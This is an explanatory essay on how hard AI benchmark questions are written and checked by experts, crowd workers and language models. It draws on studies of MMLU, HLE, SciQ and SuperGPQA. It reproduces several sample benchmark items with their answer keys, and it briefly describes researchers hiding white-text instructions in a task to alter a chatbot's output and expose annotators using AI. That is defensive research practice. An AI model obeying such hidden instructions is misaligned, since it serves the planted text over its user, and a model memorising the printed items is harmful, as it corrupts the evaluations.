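# Who should write and check hard exam questions for AI: experts, crowd annotators and language models

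## What a hard exam question needs and who can supply it

In research on language models, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems such as GPT or Claude. Many of the best-known benchmarks resemble university exams, with questions in subjects such as chemistry, law or topology, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The questions can come from experts with credentials in the field, from crowd annotators, who cost less and lack such credentials, or from language models themselves.

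The choice among experts, crowd annotators and language models became pressing because models outgrew the older tests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, presented MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students had gathered from free practice exams and other online sources. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, got 34.5% right, where random guessing among four options yields 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from the scores of top exam-takers and partly by educated guess. Several models now score above 90%, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer come with an MMLU score. In *A benchmark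 of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI said they built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 original questions from experts, because models had outgrown tests like MMLU. Models are catching up on HLE too. By August 2026 the best HLE score on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, an independent tester's results page, was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5. The same model reached 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. As the questions get harder, ordinary annotators are less able to solve them, and a person who cannot solve a question is badly placed to judge whether its official answer is right.

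### The parts of an item

An invented example, far too easy for a modern benchmark, has all the usual parts:

> Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to 130. How many zeros stand at the end of the result?
>
> (A) 14  (B) 26  (C) 31  (D) 32

The whole package is called an item and consists of the question text, the answer key (the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, here D), three distractors (wrong options) and a rationale (the author's written solution). The rationale here would explain that each final zero comes from a factor of ten, which takes a two and a five. This product has more twos than fives, so the number of fives determines the number of zeros. Of the numbers up to 130, 26 are multiples of 5. Five of those are also multiples of 25 and contribute a second five each, and 125 contributes a third. The product therefore ends in 26 + 5 + 1 = 32 zeros.

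Each distractor is the result of a particular mistake. Forgetting the extra five in 125 gives 31, forgetting the multiples of 25 gives 26, and counting only the zeros visible in 10, 20, 30 and so on through 130 gives 14. Without the options, the question becomes an exact-match item, which a model answers with a short string or number. HLE accepts both formats. Every contributor must submit the question text, an answer, a detailed rationale, the academic subject, and their name and institution.

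Under HLE's rules for contributors, questions should be "precise, unambiguous, solvable and non-searchable", which is close to a full list of what a good item needs. Its answer key must be correct, and it must have only one defensible reading. Without the words "at the end" in the example, a careful reader may also count the zeros in the middle of the number, and 32 would no longer be the answer. The item should also be difficult and resist web search, so that a model cannot look the answer up. The example fails both of these requirements because counting final zeros in a product of this kind is a stock exercise, many web pages explain the method, and current models can use it.

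These properties are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Suppose the author had forgotten 125 and marked C as the key. Every model that solved the problem correctly would then be marked wrong, and the question would look very hard from the scores. Ambiguous wording has much the same effect. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) count this confusion among the signs of a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer reliably write frontier questions, verify the reference answers, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. They think the field is already entering it.

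### Five jobs, and which of them require a solution

Making an exam question takes five jobs: finding source material, writing the text, supplying wrong answer choices, filtering for difficulty, and checking the answer key. A schoolteacher does all five alone, but benchmark makers can divide them among different workers because several don't require solving the question.

Finding material mostly requires judgement about sources. A textbook exercise comes with its answer, but the finder has to know whether the book is reliable. Writing can mean reworking an existing question or composing a new one. For *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of 26,529 questions, experts found the questions and students reworked them. The students translated texts into academic English and turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, and neither task required them to work out the answer. Composing an original question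 requires much more, although the writer may still start from the answer. For example, a chemist who has spent a year on one reaction can ask what it produces and already know the answer.

How much expertise it takes to write distractors depends on the type of question. If the answer is a single number and the key is right, every other number is wrong, so a person with no mathematics could supply 27 or 40 without doing harm, though such numbers would do little good because nobody would be tempted by them. If the question asks which of several statements is true, each distractor is a separate claim about the subject, and its writer has to know that it is false. A plausible invention may turn out to be correct, which would give the question two right answers.

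The difficulty filter, which keeps a question only if chosen models fail it, is largely mechanical. Someone runs the models and compares their answers with the answer key. That person doesn't need to understand the question, but the comparison is reliable only if the key is correct.

Certifying that the answer key is right requires someone who can solve the question, but finding out that it is wrong can be easier. Marro and colleagues note that a reader may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout but able to judge whether one particular step follows from the step before it once somebody has pointed to it. They use "witness" for evidence of an error that a person can verify from a small excerpt of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failing software test or a slip in the algebra. In the invented item, the witness against C is that 125 is 5 × 5 × 5, which a person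 who would never have thought of counting fives can confirm in seconds. For ambiguity, the witness is a pair of incompatible readings, which a careful reader with no training in the subject can sometimes produce.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this arrangement. First, a confirmed witness proves the answer wrong, but the absence of one shows only that the answer has survived the attempts made so far. Second, some areas, such as subjective evaluation, offer few witnesses, and their own trial of the method covered only mathematics. Somebody also has to find the alleged error, which usually takes an expert or a strong model.

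### Hard for people and hard for models

"Difficult" has two meanings in this field, and they come apart more than one might expect. The theory of educational testing treats difficulty as a relation between an item and the people who take it. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ stands for the test-taker's ability and β for the item's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is one half. Researchers estimate β from the answers of some particular population, so the same item can have one β for medical students and quite another for language models.

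*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how hard exam items are for students and for language models. It used four exams whose items had already been tested on real candidates, including 667 items from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each given to more than 300 medical students. The researchers gave the same items to 21 models, from small older ones such as Llama 2 up to GPT-5, and estimated difficulty from which answers the models got right and wrong. The two difficulty rankings agreed only weakly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT Math (part of the US college admission test), the highest of the four. Of the third of medical items that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. For SAT Math, the figure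 was 32.2%.

The reverse was rare. Depending on the exam, only 0 to 1.3% of the items easiest for people were answered correctly by fewer than half the models. These exams were written to distinguish between people, so the result doesn't show whether an author could deliberately write questions that are easy for humans and hard for machines. For exam-style benchmarks, though, it suggests that an author's sense that a question is hard, or a class's poor marks on it, is weak evidence that a model will fail it.

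Asking models to rate difficulty does not help much either. Li and colleagues checked whether a model gave higher difficulty ratings to the items it later got wrong. On average it did so in 56% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models are also unreliable at judging what people find hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing items, and warns against relying on models to generate items of a chosen difficulty. Predictions of human difficulty are a little better when researchers base them on how models perform as simulated candidates. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that this method can preserve much of the human ordering from easy to hard, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. A benchmark maker who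 wants to know whether an item is hard for models therefore has to run the models on it.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert, roughly, is someone who holds or is pursuing an advanced degree in the question's field, or has professional standing in it. A crowd annotator is a lower-paid contributor without credentials in that field, anyone from an anonymous online worker to a university student. Language models, the third group, can write questions, filter them by difficulty or check them. The line between experts and crowd annotators varies from study to study.

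*SuperGPQA* defines experts as people who have or are pursuing a PhD, a rule taken from GPQA, the earlier and much smaller benchmark that includes GPQA Diamond. Its "crowd-sourcing annotators" were undergraduates and master's students at leading Chinese universities, mainly Tsinghua, Peking, Zhejiang, Beihang and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They were a very different crowd from the Mechanical Turk workers who scored 34.5% on MMLU. The rule doesn't count a master's student working in her own subject as an expert, though she may be only a summer away from starting a PhD and qualifying.

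*EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the labels almost the other way round. Its experts were recruited on Prolific, which the paper describes as a crowdsourcing platform. Participants needed formal education in a field and at least three years of work in it. The pay was $15 an hour, with a bonus when the work took longer than expected. The experts wrote 2,177 questions in 32 fields. Their number is 484 in the abstract but 524 in one passage of the main text, and they came from 26 countries according to the appendix.

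A person can ask such questions without knowing the answers, however, whereas whoever writes an exam item has to supply a key. The organisers asked for challenging technical questions that participants had met in their working lives or were curious about, preferably ones that no single web page would answer in full. One participant from the field of music asked which exercises suit a singing class with a teenager who has puberphonia, a voice that stays high after puberty. Malaviya and colleagues showed that a crowd platform can supply people with working knowledge of a field at a modest hourly rate, but they did not test whether those people could write hard items with correct keys.

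Surveys of the research literature have the same problem with these labels. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), which examines how machine-learning papers describe the people who labelled their data, classes some students as "experts / professionals" because the papers mentioned a relevant qualification, which was fluency in Hindi and English in one case and familiarity with emojis in another. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) classes Prolific workers and student helpers as contractors, an intermediate category, and reserves "crowd" for the relatively anonymous workers on platforms like Mechanical Turk. A nurse who takes jobs on Prolific could therefore be an expert, a contractor or a crowdworker, depending on the scheme.

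Papers don't usually give enough detail about their annotators to settle the matter either. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers reported something about the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but about their training for only 18.7%. When the team's own human coders independently read a smaller sample of papers, they agreed well on explicit facts such as pay and less well on how to classify the annotators' expertise.

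*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. This is some evidence in favour of paying for experts, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the paper treats age as a confounder. The comparison also depends on how each benchmark is classified. *SuperGPQA*, which used doctoral students at one stage of production and undergraduates at another, could be classed as either expert or crowdsourced.

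## Questions written by crowd workers

Online workers wrote much of the material in the question-answering benchmarks of the late 2010s. The best-documented studies of their work date from 2017 to 2021. They covered school science and short reading passages, and the models they tested are now obsolete. For harder material, benchmark makers turned to experts. *SuperGPQA* first used crowd annotators to collect questions, then gave that job to experts. Other researchers have had language models write new versions of two crowd-written reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA. The older studies are still the clearest evidence of what people without credentials can write, and under what conditions.

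### Writing from a textbook paragraph

A person who knows no chemistry can write a correct chemistry question if they have a text that contains the answer. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, used this idea to build SciQ, a set of 13,679 multiple-choice science questions written by 175 Mechanical Turk workers. They had first tried to generate questions automatically, but the programs selected unsuitable text and produced incoherent questions and poor distractors.

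The SciQ questions were based on 28 textbooks, from elementary school to introductory college level. Simple rules removed unsuitable paragraphs, such as those that referred to a graph or a worksheet. Each worker saw three of the remaining paragraphs and chose one to write a question about, or rejected all three if none was suitable, which happened 12.1% of the time. The question had to concern a general principle, and the paragraph had to contain a clear answer of at most three words. The job paid 30 cents.

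A second worker, for 20 cents, judged whether the question could appear in a school science exam and whether its answer was false. These workers approved 92.8% of the questions. The same worker then supplied the distractors with help from a small statistical model that Welbl and colleagues had trained on 3,705 real exam questions. The model suggested six distractors. The worker could use at most two of them and had to write at least one. The team added the last rule after finding in a pilot that it made people engage more with the task. For a question whose answer was nitrogen, the model suggested oxygen, hydrogen, calcium and silicon, but also "nutrient" and "soil", which aren't elements. In the finished set, 36.1% of the distractors came from the model. The whole project cost $10,415, or about 76 cents per item.

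Welbl and colleagues tested whether SciQ's questions resembled real exam questions by showing people 100 pairs, each with one real question and one from SciQ, and asking which was real. They chose correctly 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. But with only 100 pairs, the true rate could be above 60%. The judges were also crowd workers, so an experienced science teacher might have done better.

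The comparison was also about style, and a question can look authentic and have a wrong key. One item in SciQ asks for the least dangerous radioactive decay and gives alpha decay as the answer. The worker took this faithfully from the textbook paragraph, but a physicist would ask whether the source is outside or inside the body, because substances that emit alpha particles are especially harmful when inhaled or swallowed. In a separate test, 13 people with web access answered 50 items each and agreed with the key 87.8% of the time. The disagreements came from a mixture of their own mistakes and faults in the items.

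SciQ was not very hard even in 2017. A simple text-search program scored 80.0%, and the multiple-choice questions were trivial when the source paragraph was provided. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018) gave its workers a harder task. Each received one science fact, thought of a second, common fact that could be combined with it, and wrote a four-option question that needed both. Answering the question in the title, for example, requires knowing that metals conduct electricity and that armour is made of metal.

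Crowd workers can also supply distractors through their own mistakes. *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2019) collected free-text answers from Mechanical Turk workers and looked for mistakes that several people had made independently, since a shared mistake probably reflects a common misconception. The workers don't need to know the right answer, but somebody has to separate the wrong answers from the right ones. The study was about tests for human students. It is uncertain whether the same misconceptions would lead language models to wrong answers, because the questions that are hard for humans only weakly match those that are hard for models.

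### A trial of four ways to get difficult questions

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial to find out how to make crowd-written questions harder. Mechanical Turk workers read short English passages and wrote two four-option questions about each. The researchers assigned each worker to one of four conditions.

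Baseline workers only wrote questions. Workers in the justification condition also wrote one to three sentences explaining how to reach the answer and what made the question challenging. Those in the two feedback conditions completed a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, they received a message with their difficulty and creativity scores, the share of their questions that graders found ambiguous, and their best and worst examples. Only the top 80% advanced to the next round, and 20% of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

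The two feedback conditions differed in who did the grading. In one, three researchers graded every round. In the other, researchers graded the tutorial and the first practice round, then promoted the best 20% of the workers to grade the rest. The researchers specialised in language understanding, and the passages came from genres an ordinary reader can follow, such as letters, travel writing and fiction. The trial therefore tested expertise in making good questions rather than subject knowledge.

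Models can score low because questions are faulty or because they are hard, so Nangia and colleagues measured the gap between human and model accuracy. Ten other workers answered each of about 500 questions per condition. The table gives the gap for RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, two models of the time, on the questions where all the answers agreed.

| Condition | Share of sampled questions with unanimous answers | Human lead over RoBERTa | Human lead over UnifiedQA |
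|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Written justification | 65% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback from workers | 59% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from experts | 58% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Feedback from other workers widened it for RoBERTa but narrowed it for UnifiedQA. Written justifications did not help. The worker-graded questions also cost more, at $5 each compared with $3.76 for the expert-graded ones, or $4.23 including the experts' time.

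The measured benefit of expert feedback depends partly on excluding disputed questions. Across the whole ten-answer sample, the gap between people and UnifiedQA was no wider in the expert condition (3.0 points) than at baseline (3.3 points), because human accuracy also fell, from 95.9% to 92.8%. Writers who tried to make questions difficult also wrote more questions on which readers disagreed. A comparison with the baseline also cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, since the workers who finished had survived several eliminations and earned bonuses of $5, $7 and $10.

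The two feedback conditions make a fairer comparison because they shared the tutorial, the eliminations and the bonuses. In the worker-graded condition, difficulty rose most between the first and second practice rounds, just after the only practice round that experts graded. This suggests that much of the rise in difficulty came from the experts' judgement.

Even so, UnifiedQA, a 2021 model, correctly answered 92.5% of the unanimous questions from the expert condition, the most successful method. The team estimated that two other crowd-written tests, QuAIL and CosmosQA, were harder. Their makers had steered workers towards particular kinds of reasoning, such as about time or cause, though they had also used different kinds of passages.

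### Guessable answers, stock phrases and easy money

Crowd-written items often contain surface cues, features that help a model find the answer without the knowledge or reading that the question is supposed to test. Nangia and colleagues tested for these cues by giving RoBERTa only part of each item. Given the four options without the passage or question, it scored 34 to 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that gain could have come from option length. Correct options tended to be longer than wrong ones, and a rule based only on length scored between 31.5% and 34.3%. True statements often need qualifications, and a writer in a hurry has little reason to word the false ones as carefully.

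RoBERTa scored 69.9% on the baseline items and 52.0% on those written with expert feedback when given the passage and the options but not the question. Many baseline answers were one or two words copied from the passage, so a model could often choose the option that fitted the text without using the question.

Software can catch the cruder cues. For *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, an automatic check rejected questions that contained negation words such as "not", "none" or "can't", and required the four options to be either all short or all longer than three words. Such cues are still a problem, and *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, includes a check for shortcuts in the options and a list of 19 rules for writing items.

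Repeated templates are another common fault. Welbl and colleagues gave their workers textbook paragraphs partly because people who write many questions in a row tend to reuse the same words and structures. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, stock questions such as "Which of the following is true?" made up 3% of the baseline sample but 15% of the expert-feedback sample, which was the hardest. A template doesn't necessarily make a question easy, since the difficulty can lie in the options. But it reduces variety, and a benchmark full of near-copies covers less than you would expect from its size.

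Paying a fixed amount per task encourages both faults. Baseline workers in the trial received $3.50 for two questions, which the researchers expected to take 12 to 15 minutes. A worker who copied a two-word answer from the passage earned the same in less time. Answer options averaged 3.7 words at baseline and 9.1 words with expert feedback.

The justifications had the same problem. Of 100 that the researchers read, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were empty remarks like "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The others were generally much better and often explained why a particular distractor was wrong. Nobody had screened the justifications or tied payment to their quality. HLE's requirement for a detailed rationale could fail in the same way if nobody read the rationales.

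### Paid writers who use language models

These studies could assume that the workers wrote their own text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested that assumption about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract and recorded their keystrokes. Their classifier, trained on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, attributed between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries to a model, depending on the confidence threshold. At the stricter threshold, it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which is some evidence against false alarms.

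*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% without restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who had left strong evidence of model use admitted it.

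Newer estimates of language model use vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who said they had used a model. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Some of the Mechanical Turk responses may not have come from independent people, since 40.8% came from closely related internet addresses.

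Asking people not to use AI seemed to be enough on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin found no model use among the 50 people they asked. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting instead, but still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using models. Very low-quality responses, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, now made up 29.4% of the total. The 8% on Prolific may also be too low, because *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites earlier research in which 34% of participants on a major platform said they used models for open-ended questions.

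Researchers who buy crowd-written text often suspect that a model wrote some of it, but they lack a good way to deal with this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen responses they believed a model had written. They judged mostly by writing style and by how fast the worker had finished. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded these responses, and six kept them without special treatment.

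All these figures concern summaries and survey answers, and they may not carry over to exam questions. Still, workers can paste a textbook paragraph and the question-writing instructions into a chatbot as easily as they can paste a medical abstract, and writing an exam question takes more effort than most survey answers.

Contractors hired for their expertise also use language models to do their work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models had been fired for this. An internal document instructed reviewers not to use detection software, because it was unreliable, and not to tell suspects what had given them away. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes experts who break the rule.

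Futurism described internal documents from Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE, about a separate programme to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to this supposedly expert programme submitted gibberish and reasoning written by GPT. Some teams now design tasks to catch annotators who use language models. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) caught one in a pilot, then hid instructions in white text that would affect a chatbot's output if someone pasted in the whole task.

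It matters less if crowd workers use language models to write exam questions than if they use them to answer surveys, because a survey is meant to collect the respondent's own opinion, while a question can be good whoever wrote it. In the Prolific experiments, the summaries attributed to models preserved more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the others did (40.1% compared with 31.2%). But they were also more alike, which is a drawback when a benchmark maker hires many writers to get varied questions. A benchmark maker who is content with model-written questions can also get them directly from a model, probably for less money.

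The greater danger is to the checking. If the worker who writes a question and the worker who checks it consult the same chatbot, they will tend to agree on its mistakes. The benchmark's answer key then contains a wrong answer, and that chatbot and similar models are marked correct when they give it.

### When the workers cannot solve the question

SciQ's second worker could usually judge whether the answer to a school science question was right, and the workers who answered questions in the Nangia trial had the passage in front of them. Even then, crowd annotators were poor judges of quality. Nangia and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Experts grading questions for ambiguity, difficulty, creativity and distractors reached 0.65, while workers reached 0.33. *BenchMarker* used labels from its own team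 instead of hiring crowd annotators, citing an earlier finding that crowd annotators disagreed with experts 25% of the time.

Organisers usually try to make the answer key more reliable by having several workers answer each question and taking a vote. Suppose five people independently answer a four-option question, and any answer chosen by at least three is accepted. If each person is right 90% of the time, the vote produces the right answer 99% of the time. On MMLU, however, Mechanical Turk workers were right only 34.5% of the time. At that rate, if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, three or more would agree on the right answer for 23% of the questions and on the same wrong answer for 22%. The organisers would discard over half of the questions, and almost half of the keys they accepted would be wrong. In practice, the vote would do better on easier questions and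 worse where one wrong option was especially tempting.

Removing the weakest workers may not help either. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Mechanical Turk workers judge from tweets how long the people who posted them would stay in a city. They discarded about 30% of the annotations for failed checks or random clicking. They also estimated each worker's competence from the pattern of agreement among the workers, without an answer key, then removed the lowest-scoring worker and repeated this until the others agreed well enough. This is reasonable when most people can do the task, but in a set of topology questions, the one worker who had studied topology could get the lowest score for disagreeing with the rest.

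## Questions found by experts and rewritten by students

For *SuperGPQA*, experts found existing questions that came with answers, students rewrote them, and language models and experts inspected the results. The students were not asked to solve hard questions or to vote on the answers.

The benchmark's 26,529 items cover 285 subfields, from quantum mechanics to dance studies, with at least 50 items in each. *SuperGPQA* reports more than 80 expert annotators. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company that built the benchmark with an open-source community called M-A-P, gives a total of nearly 100 people working over half a year in its announcement, *Doubao (Seed) Team Launched SuperGPQA* (2025). If both figures are right, fewer than 20 of those people were not experts. The paper attributes the rewriting to students, but the announcement attributes it to experts. The paper is probably the better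 guide because it is much more detailed and includes the instructions that the annotators followed.

### Finding the material

At first, students looked for the material themselves. Experts reviewed the finished questions and kept finding them too easy or unreliable. According to ByteDance, only 37% of these early questions passed expert review, and over 60% of the labelling resources were wasted.

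The students came from leading universities, so they probably lacked knowledge of the field rather than general ability. To judge a source, you need to know which textbooks in a field are careful and which problems its graduate students consider routine. The order of the work also meant that each mistake wasted more work, because a student had already rewritten the question and supplied its options by the time an expert rejected it.

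The team then let only experts choose the sources, and gave them an order of preference:

1. worked examples with solutions from textbooks
2. calculation and reasoning problems with solutions from websites
3. multiple-choice questions that require reasoning, with solutions from websites
4. other multiple-choice questions with solutions from websites
5. questions that have an answer but no solution, if an expert considers the answer correct

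A written solution matters because a checker can follow it step by step instead of solving the whole problem. The team ranked calculation problems above ready-made multiple-choice questions because it found that calculation problems, once converted, usually separated strong models from weak ones better. The material also had to be suitable for graduate students, free of regional bias, usable under copyright law and answerable without a picture.

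Experts had to attach a screenshot of each original question, which made the later inspection much faster. A screenshot can expose slips like the one in a rejected question about the heat capacity of an iron cube. The cube starts at 70°C and goes into 100 g of water at 20°C, and both end at 23°C. The question cannot be solved because it omits the mass of the iron. The water gains about 1,255 joules while the iron cools by 47 degrees, so the answer key of 0.453 would be right for a cube of about 59 g. If the source gave that mass, a reviewer could restore it from the screenshot in seconds, but a screenshot does not help when the source itself is wrong.

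The answers to textbook examples are likely to be right because many readers have worked through them, but a language model may have seen them in training. ByteDance criticises older benchmarks for relying indiscriminately on textbook examples and online question banks, which models can answer from memory, yet worked textbook examples were the first choice for *SuperGPQA*. Writing new answer options for an old problem makes it look different but doesn't change its solution, and many of these items would probably fail HLE's requirement that questions be non-searchable. The *SuperGPQA* team accepted less originality in return for more reliable answer keys and much greater coverage.

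That coverage is uneven. The team gathered a similar number of reference books for each subfield, but 77.2% of the final items came from science, engineering and medicine, where more questions met the standards for quality and difficulty. Sociology has 143 items and military science has 205.

### Wrong answers on exercise websites

*SuperGPQA* reports that some annotators, including experts, used exercise websites to confirm their reasoning and answers. Many of the websites' answers were wrong, even some marked as verified, and correcting the resulting answer keys took a lot of time and money.

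Even an expert who can solve a problem can make this error. Anyone who works through hundreds of problems will make some mistakes, so it is natural to check each answer against a published solution. If the two differ, the expert can easily assume that the website is right.

GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini-flash often gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty steps, so checking an answer with a language model did not solve the problem. The team concluded that the solutions had probably leaked into the models' training data. An annotator could therefore find a wrong answer on a website, get the same answer from a model, and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

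ByteDance also reports that GPT-4o's answers matched those on exercise websites 67.3% of the time, and takes this as a sign of leaked data. This is weak evidence on its own, because if most of the websites' answers are correct, a model that solves the problems without having seen the answers will also match them most of the time. Matching wrong answers are stronger evidence, especially when the faulty steps match too, since there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong.

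The team still allowed websites afterwards, but an expert now had to decide which ones to trust. Three of the five categories in its order of preference involve websites, and ByteDance lists "authoritative exercise websites" among the trusted sources. Expert review should help, although some experts had previously trusted the bad sites.

### Turning a calculation into ten options

The students first copied each question, usually with text-recognition software, and translated it into academic English if necessary. They added missing context, such as the country whose law a question was about. They converted questions without options to multiple choice and added options to those that had only a few. Each question needed four to ten options, preferably ten, and the final average was 9.67. Software compared each new question with the existing ones to catch duplicates.

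One of the sample items in *SuperGPQA* is a converted radio problem. A transmitter sends out 10 W at a frequency of 900 MHz. The transmitting antenna has a gain of 2 and the receiving antenna a gain of 3, which means that they concentrate the signal by those factors. The question asks for the power at a receiver 10 km away and for the path loss, defined here as the transmitted power divided by the received power. The standard formula for received power in free space is

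P_R = P_T × G_T × G_R × (λ / 4πd)²,

where P_T is the transmitted power, G_T and G_R are the gains, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency, or about 0.333 m. Dividing it by 4π × 10,000 m gives 2.653 × 10⁻⁶. The received power is therefore 10 × 2 × 3 × (2.653 × 10⁻⁶)² = 4.22 × 10⁻¹⁰ W, and the path loss is 10 / (4.22 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 2.37 × 10¹⁰, or 103.75 decibels.

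To convert such a problem, the student copies this result from the source as the key and adds nine distractors. Every option has to contain both quantities the question asks for. The team rejected another item, about an electric field, because it contained two questions but its options answered only one.

The instructions recommended distractors based on common mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a rounding error. Language models wrote many of the distractors. The software picked one of four models at random (Claude 3.5, GPT-4, Doubao or Qwen2.5-72B) and gave it the question, the existing options and the correct answer. The model had to introduce a "subtle mathematical error", and the annotator then checked the result. Models had a larger role here than in SciQ, where a worker could use at most two suggested distractors.

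The nine distractors in the radio item are all wrong, as they should be, but they are not very good. Four of the ten options contain the correct formula. For each of these four, the table compares the stated path loss with the loss calculated from the option's own power figure.

| Option | Received power | Path loss as printed | 10 W divided by the received power |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.07 × 10⁻¹¹ W | 1.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.97 × 10¹¹ |
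| C | 1.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ W | 4.81 × 10⁹ | 5.75 × 10¹⁰ |
| E | 2.93 × 10⁻¹⁰ W | 6.29 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹⁰ |
| I (key) | 4.22 × 10⁻¹⁰ W | 2.37 × 10¹⁰ | 2.37 × 10¹⁰ |

Only the correct option has consistent numbers. Every option states that the loss is the transmitted power divided by the received power, but the figures in five of the six options with an altered formula do not satisfy this, and the sixth gives a decibel figure that does not match its path loss. A test-taker who knows nothing about radio could therefore find the answer by division. The numbers also do not come from the altered formulas, since options A and F both replace 4π with 3π but their power figures differ by a factor of more than 200.

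A distractor based on a real mistake would be harder to spot. Someone who forgets the gain of the receiving antenna gets 1.41 × 10⁻¹⁰ W and a loss of 7.11 × 10¹⁰, which are consistent. But whoever writes that option must follow the solution and know where people go wrong, which is the sort of expertise this division of labour was meant to save.

The students also labelled each item easy, middle or hard, using expert judgements and the models' responses. Some models did worse on the hard items, as the labels would predict. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, got 44.8% of the easy items right and 20.0% of the hard ones. But o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 53.1% on the easy items and 56.2% on the hard ones at its highest setting. About 95% of the hard items came from science and engineering, where many questions require calculation, while more than half of the easy items came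 from other disciplines. A model trained to reason can do better on a long calculation than on an obscure fact about dance. Easy items may also have had more faulty keys, which would lower every good model's score on them.

### Distractors that are accidentally correct

False statements are harder to produce as distractors than wrong numbers, and about 58% of the items in *SuperGPQA*, including almost 97% of those in medicine, require no calculation. The team found that students often misjudged whether a generated distractor was incorrect.

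The strong models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had particular difficulty writing suitable options for questions that ask which statement is correct or incorrect. One rejected question asked which of ten statements about the function of gastrointestinal motility, the movement of food through the gut, was incorrect. The intended answer was that motility breaks large food molecules into smaller ones. But the distractors included two other incorrect statements, that motility stimulates enzyme production in the pancreas and that it maintains the acidity of the stomach.

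Reviewers can miss this fault even when they reject the item. Another question asked how, according to the philosopher W. D. Ross, we learn of our prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them). The answer marked correct was that we first see the rightness of particular acts and then grasp general principles. The reviewer complained that the question gave no background on Ross, which a philosophy student would not need. A more serious problem is that many philosophers would accept the distractor "by intuitively understanding moral obligations" as a summary of Ross's view, since he is one of the best-known intuitionists in ethics.

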